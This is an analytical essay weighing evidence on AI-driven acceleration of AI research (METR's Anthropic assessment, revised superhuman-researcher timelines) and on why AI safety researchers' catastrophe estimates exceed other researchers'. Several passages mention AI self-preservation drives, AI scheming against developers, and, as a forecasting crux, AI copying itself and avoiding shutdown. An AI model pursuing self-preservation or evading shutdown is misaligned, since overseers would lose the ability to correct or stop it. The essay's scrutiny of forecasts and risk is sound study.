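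Their main evidence was five days old. From August to October, METR staff had examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They tracked an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

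METR also guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The AI Futures Project concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. If the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and 80 percent of that is 0.72, so AI alone would bring the pace to about 1.7. The table repeats the calculation with other inputs.

| Overall pace | 80% of the extra due to AI | 50% due to AI |
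|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 1.95 |

According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, the original scenario would have reached 1.7 in about April 2027. On this measure, actual progress had gone from behind the scenario to five months ahead of it.

The benchmark curve is public, but much of the support for the 80 percent figure is not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of Anthropic's models.

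There was already some outside evidence that progress had sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong signs of acceleration on three of four public measures. However, Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, and a better training method can speed up progress whether or not AI helped researchers find it.

### What forecasters had expected in 2025

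METR and the Forecasting Research Institute had asked about this kind of acceleration in a 2025 pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters. The experts had done AI research or had experience forecasting AI, so they weren't typical of AI researchers.

The question used "effective compute", which measures progress by how much more computing power older methods would have needed to match a new model. Forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The experts' median was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. When they assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were almost equal, at 20.5 and 18 percent.

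METR's finding at Anthropic doesn't settle that question, because it covers one company for one year and the pace was about double, not triple. If the benchmark index tracks effective compute, a year at 1.9 times the old pace would have to be followed by one at 4.1 times for the two to average 3. The baselines also differ. METR compared the latest year with March 2024 to October 2025, when progress may already have been faster than in 2018 to 2024. The result moves toward the outcome that the experts considered more likely than the superforecasters did, but the event could still fail to happen, and then the superforecasters would have the better score.

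The AI Futures Project's new forecast is much bolder than either group's. AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027 would make a threefold acceleration before 2029 very plausible. The forecasts aren't directly comparable, because the team assumes no deliberate slowdown and had over a year of extra evidence.

### A model that the data surprised

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model, the most aggressive one, put the chance of an AI-driven pace of 1.7 or more by November at less than 4 percent. To reach even odds, someone who trusted that model would need METR's evidence to be at least 24 times as likely if the pace was that high as if it was lower. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3 or 3, so its estimate is probably not that decisive. Either the model was badly wrong or the new figure deserves considerable doubt.

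Lifland and colleagues mostly blamed the model and listed possible causes, but could not reach strong conclusions about what had gone wrong. They then left the model's settings unchanged and used only the simulated futures that had reached 1.7 by November, which gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman researcher. The obvious weakness is that a faulty model can match the November figure for the wrong reason and still mispredict what follows. When they also required the futures to match a slower pace in May, the median moved later.

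Their case also rests on simple methods. Extending the recent rate of improvement without further acceleration gave dates between July and the end of 2027. Others gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. But several of these methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so an error in either would shift several dates at once.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the team drew from it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but it didn't rule out faster growth in the compute researchers use for experiments. If experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress in one model would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks such growth is likely, because a company has good reason to give its researchers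 more experiment compute as they become more productive.

He also doubts that making AI better at AI research will quickly make it better at everything else, because other fields need data that a laboratory can't generate by itself. METR's assessment contains no evidence on this. The team partly allows for it, since they are less confident in their forecasts of AI that beats experts at every task than in their forecasts of AI that beats them at research.

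Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thinks people are right to shorten their timelines but should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing this pace. If he is right, the team's mistake was giving too little weight to company insiders.

### Inside information and shared sources

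In April the team had written that some AI company researchers it respected expected automated research sooner than it did. It gave their views a little weight, because many other researchers had longer timelines. If automation does arrive in 2027, those insiders will have been more accurate than the team on this question. But choosing which insiders to respect may introduce bias, since people tend to respect those whose reasoning resembles their own.

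The staff surveys show how insider information can mislead. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's survey of how much AI helped its employees and concluded that it provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and its wording. In August, the AI Futures Project used survey results from Anthropic anyway. Lifland and colleagues assumed that employees exaggerate, but argued that the trend is still informative if they exaggerate by a similar amount each time. That argument is fair, but it fails if employees become more enthusiastic as the company's models improve.

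By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she estimated that researchers would have to work roughly ten times as fast to double overall progress, and noted that this fits the polls surprisingly well. She reasoned that researchers must speed up by much more than overall progress does, because faster research is only one source of progress and research needs computing power as well as people.

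Tadepalli thinks such figures are implausible. Under his assumptions, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, and the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep the newest models. Tadepalli calculates that this implies only a 1.3-fold speed-up. But OpenAI's question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, so that figure excludes any speed-up GPT-5.2 already provided.

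Insiders don't always exaggerate in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research in July, while 新智元 reports that both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they hadn't. A company may have reasons to play down a risk as well as to promote its products, so readers can't tell from its stake alone which way to correct its figures.

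The people interpreting this information are also closely connected. Cotra thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her article, and Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, for help with modelling. Kokotajlo had used a private estimate from Greenblatt in August and partly deferred to him and Lifland on how fast uplift was doubling. Tadepalli, who disagrees with them about 2027, relies on Greenblatt's model too. They argue openly and often disagree, but an error in Greenblatt's model could mislead both sides.

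METR's access let its staff examine evidence that no outside crowd could see. Forecasters who then revised their timelines were relying on METR's reading of that evidence, much like the later players in the urn game, who hear the earlier guesses without seeing the draws. They will have gained a great deal from this one well-placed source if METR read the evidence correctly, but if it didn't, their agreement with one another won't reveal the mistake.

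## Estimates of AI catastrophe inside and outside the AI safety community

The forecasts of automated AI research will prove right or wrong by the end of 2027. An estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity is much harder to check, because the deadline is usually decades away and, if the forecast came true, nobody would be alive to score it. People who work on AI safety give higher estimates than other AI researchers and form a closer community. Without outcomes to score, the only evidence is about who joins each group, what its members read and what would change their minds.

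### Surveys with different wordings

*"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) describes a two-question survey sent in May 2021 to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. They worked at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Open Philanthropy and research centres at Oxford and Berkeley, or had recently left OpenAI.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the comparable answers from the 2023 survey of conference authors. AI Impacts received replies from 2,778 of 18,459 working email addresses and randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a similar question beforehand.

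| Group | Response rate | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers, 2021 | 38% | Future drastically worse than it could have been, for lack of technical safety research | 20% |
| Safety researchers, 2021 | 38% | The same, because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | 30% |
| Conference authors, 2023 | 15% | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
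| Conference authors, 2023 | 15% | The same, because humans can't control AI | 10% |
| Conference authors, 2023 | 15% | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
| Harvard audience, 2026 | Not given | Close to the first question for conference authors | 40–60% |

The safety researchers' medians are four to six times the conference authors' median answer to the most general question, but part of that gap comes from the wording. A wonderful future that could have been far better still counts as "drastically worse than it could have been", so the same person should give a higher number in answer to Bensinger's questions. The gap also shrinks to roughly a factor of two when means are compared, since the conference authors' mean was 16 percent and the safety researchers' means were about 30 and 40 percent.

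The wording of the question alone doubled the conference authors' median estimate. Those asked about extinction from AI in general gave a median of 5 percent, while those asked only about extinction through loss of control gave 10 percent. These medians are inconsistent because the general risk includes loss of control and so must be at least as likely.

The Harvard audience was the most worried group by far. Its members had only chosen to attend an event about AI risk, which suggests that a group can have very high estimates without close ties between its members. The organisers' slight changes to the wording and the major advances in AI since 2023 may also have contributed.

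Close ties among safety researchers don't guarantee agreement. Their individual answers in 2021 ranged from about 2 to 98 percent. Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put more than 10 percent on an outcome much like the one in his first question. Of the 19 respondents in that group, 11 (58 percent) did. Like the most worried participants in the 2022 tournament, he had overestimated how worried his colleagues were.

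### What AI experts disagree about

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts how much they agreed with various statements, but did not ask for probabilities. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10 percent) replied. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

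| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

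The groups nearly agree that advanced AIs will try to preserve themselves. They disagree much more about whether people could switch such systems off.

All nine of the safety researchers' averages in the survey are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven researchers answered. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey.

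Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. About 63 percent of respondents knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek certain things, such as their own survival. People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. The causation could also run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about the risks.

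Field's own experiment gives the unfamiliarity explanation little support. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages, three of which warned about advanced technology, and their opinions hardly changed. But only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, and each read for less than five minutes, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

### Older comparisons

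Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had found a similar split in surveys from 2012 and 2013. Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence, 65 percent of whom responded, gave an average 24 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly for humanity. Of the 100 most-cited AI authors, 29 replied, giving an average of 8 percent. The two groups differed less on timing, with median dates of 2040 and 2050, respectively, for an even chance of human-level AI.

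In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, made over several decades, and found that experts and non-experts gave similar dates. More than a third predicted that it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. If expertise made so little difference to the dates, it may not have made risk estimates any more reliable. However, those predictions predate the tests that forecasters now use to measure AI's progress.

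### Funders, forums and fellowships

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The community formed from overlapping circles interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future. According to the paper, AI forecasting helps sustain it, along with online forums, career advice, research papers and prize competitions. In one example, a computer science student joins a club, reads the forums, takes a job at an AI company and keeps up with safety research through the same forums.

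Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes the ties in more detail. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. A small circle of donors linked to effective altruism also pays for much of the training of new researchers. METR has hired from AI companies and from organisations that fund or recruit for the field. Many researchers live with, date or work beside one another, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, so this criticism of the field's insularity relies on the same donor.

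Parts of the AI safety community are selective about who can join. Many researchers publish on the web forum LessWrong, whose offshoot, the Alignment Forum, admits only people who have earned the trust of existing members; working on AI alignment for a living isn't enough. When the AI researcher David Krueger asked colleagues outside academia why they didn't publish at ordinary machine-learning conferences, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

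Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured some of these ties in 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety specialists 73.5 percent of the time. Ethics researchers, who mostly study present harms such as biased decisions, collaborated within their own field 68.2 percent of the time. The two groups are almost equally closed but have reached very different conclusions about existential risk, which many in AI ethics consider a distraction.

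These figures measure insularity only roughly. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keywords, and their safety category includes technical work on reliability that has little to do with extinction. About half of the researchers with two or more papers had written on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, so they missed much of the work that safety researchers never submit to a conference.

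### How close ties could distort an estimate

Selection can make a group's estimate high before its members have influenced one another. Suppose 900 AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent and another 100 put it at 30 percent. If one in a hundred of the first group and one in five of the second go into safety work, the new field has 9 members at 2 percent and 20 at 30 percent. Its median is 30 percent, compared with 2 percent among the researchers who didn't move. Safety researchers who stop worrying also have a reason to leave, which would raise the median further, but none of these surveys followed people who left.

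The survey of conference authors might have a similar problem if worried people were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that this had much effect. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Only about 10 percent said they had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject a little or very little, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5 percent.

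That largely rebuts the claim that worried respondents inflated the median, but it also makes the number less informative. People who have hardly thought about a question and still answer 5 percent may just be picking a small round number. In the tournament organisers' survey, members of the public cut such estimates drastically after seeing the odds of other rare events, but nobody had shown those odds to the conference authors to see whether they would do the same.

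Members may also defer to the same few people. According to Transformer, many leading safety researchers credit the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with drawing them into the field. It also quotes researchers who worry about groupthink because a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers on AIs that scheme against their developers. Deference is sensible when those people know more, but it makes everyone's errors more correlated, so a hundred estimates may contain only a few independent judgments. The wide range of answers to Bensinger in 2021 suggests that deference was far from complete then.

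A reader may also count one argument many times. Suppose someone starts with a 5 percent estimate, which is odds of 1 to 19, and one good argument triples those odds, raising the estimate to about 14 percent. This person then meets five safety researchers who each started at 5 percent and now say 14. What this person should conclude depends on how many different arguments persuaded the researchers.

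| Separate arguments behind the five estimates | Odds | Justified estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| 2 | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| 3 | 27 to 19 | 59% |
| 5 | 243 to 19 | 93% |

If all five heard the same argument, treating their estimates as independent raises the combined estimate from 14 percent to 93 percent. Averaging avoids this mistake, since the average is 14 percent in every row. But community members can still make it when they raise their own estimates because so many colleagues seem worried. Sceptics who all rely on one counterargument can make the same mistake in the other direction.

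No one knows how much any of this has raised the community's estimates. Researchers could find out by asking people for an estimate before they join the field and again some years later, and recording which arguments and whose opinions changed their minds.

### Replies from the community's side

Selection also affects less worried people. Someone who expects AI research to end in disaster has a good reason not to do it, and Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent optimists about the field. In the 2023 survey, 68 percent of respondents thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Selection therefore can't justify ignoring the safety researchers and trusting the conference authors. Averaging the two groups' estimates may not cancel the biases either, because they may not be equally large.

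Another reply is that people worried about AI catastrophe took fast AI progress seriously when others didn't. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the AI Digest respondents' outlook as fairly common in the AI safety community, and the respondents' median forecasts for AI research benchmarks were mostly right. In 2023, conference authors expected AI to take 27 years to reach an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. By October 2026, AI had solved or made progress on hundreds of open mathematical problems.

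Correctly predicting fast AI progress should lend some credibility to a forecaster's high estimate of risk, because fast progress is one step in many arguments for high risk. Suppose such an argument requires that very capable AI arrives soon, that it has dangerous goals and that people fail to stop it. If each has a 50 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 12.5 percent. Becoming certain of the first raises that chance to 25 percent but leaves the other two as uncertain as before. There was also no correlation in the 2022 tournament between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk.

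The community's defenders can also say that an argument should be judged on its merits, whoever holds it. That is right for readers who can examine the argument, since friendships among its supporters don't make its premises false. But someone who cites a median of 20 or 30 percent is relying on the judgment of the people who gave the estimates, so it matters how they were chosen and how many of them formed their views independently.

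### Eight weeks of argument between 22 people

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who weren't, for the study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The worried participants were all domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in effective altruism.

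The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. At the start, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 was 25 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.1 percent. After eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, the medians were 20 percent and 0.12 percent. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4.

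The sceptics and the worried participants converged little, even though the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median worried participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also thought that by 2100 AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant areas. The sceptics put the chance at 90 percent and the worried group at 88 percent.

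Much of their disagreement was about what happens afterwards and how soon. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the worried group gave a probability of 40 percent and the sceptics 30 percent. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, and they trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more.

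### What would change their minds by 2030

Participants also looked for cruxes, events that would change their estimates and would mostly be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1 percent chance, but such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent, according to Rodriguez and Harris's interview with Ezra Karger. If nobody had found such abilities by 2030, the worried group would become less worried.

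On average, the researchers expected the answer to this question to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 percent. The expected narrowing comes from the two sides' disagreement about how likely the finding is. If they agreed on that, they couldn't expect the gap to narrow on average, because anyone who expects to become less worried should lower their estimate today.

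Suppose a worried participant puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 25 percent and a sceptic puts it at 0.1 percent. The worried participant thinks the finding has an even chance of occurring, and would move to 35 percent if it does and 15 percent if it doesn't. If the finding doesn't occur, the gap between the two shrinks from about 25 points to 15. If it does, the gap grows to 34 points, even though the sceptic's estimate has risen tenfold to 1 percent.

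The two sides mostly wanted different evidence. The developments that would most change the worried group's views included progress in making AI systems safe and a year-long war between major powers, which might speed up investment in AI. The sceptics would respond more to new lethal technologies or to an AI harmfully seeking power. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's near-term economic effects or from many of the usual measures of its abilities, so even a perfect record in the benchmark contests would have done little to settle their disagreement.

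The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap between 20 and 0.12 percent doesn't measure the distance between typical experts and typical superforecasters. In the comments under the institute's summary, one superforecaster argued that a long argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade intelligent people who study it for weeks. A participant replied that the organisers had picked these superforecasters for their low estimates, and that several of the worried group had equally good or better records on short-run geopolitical questions.

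The definition of catastrophe also matters. Another commenter thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes he expected, because AIs could take control while the economy grew and many people stayed alive. The gap between the groups remained large when the organisers asked about one milder outcome, the death of more than 60 percent of humanity within five years. The worried group gave it a 32 percent chance and the sceptics 1 percent.

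One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is mainly because people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence, although wanting to fit in may also play a part. In either group, a few respected colleagues who change their estimates may therefore lead others to change theirs. Any gain in accuracy would depend on whether those colleagues had examined new evidence themselves.
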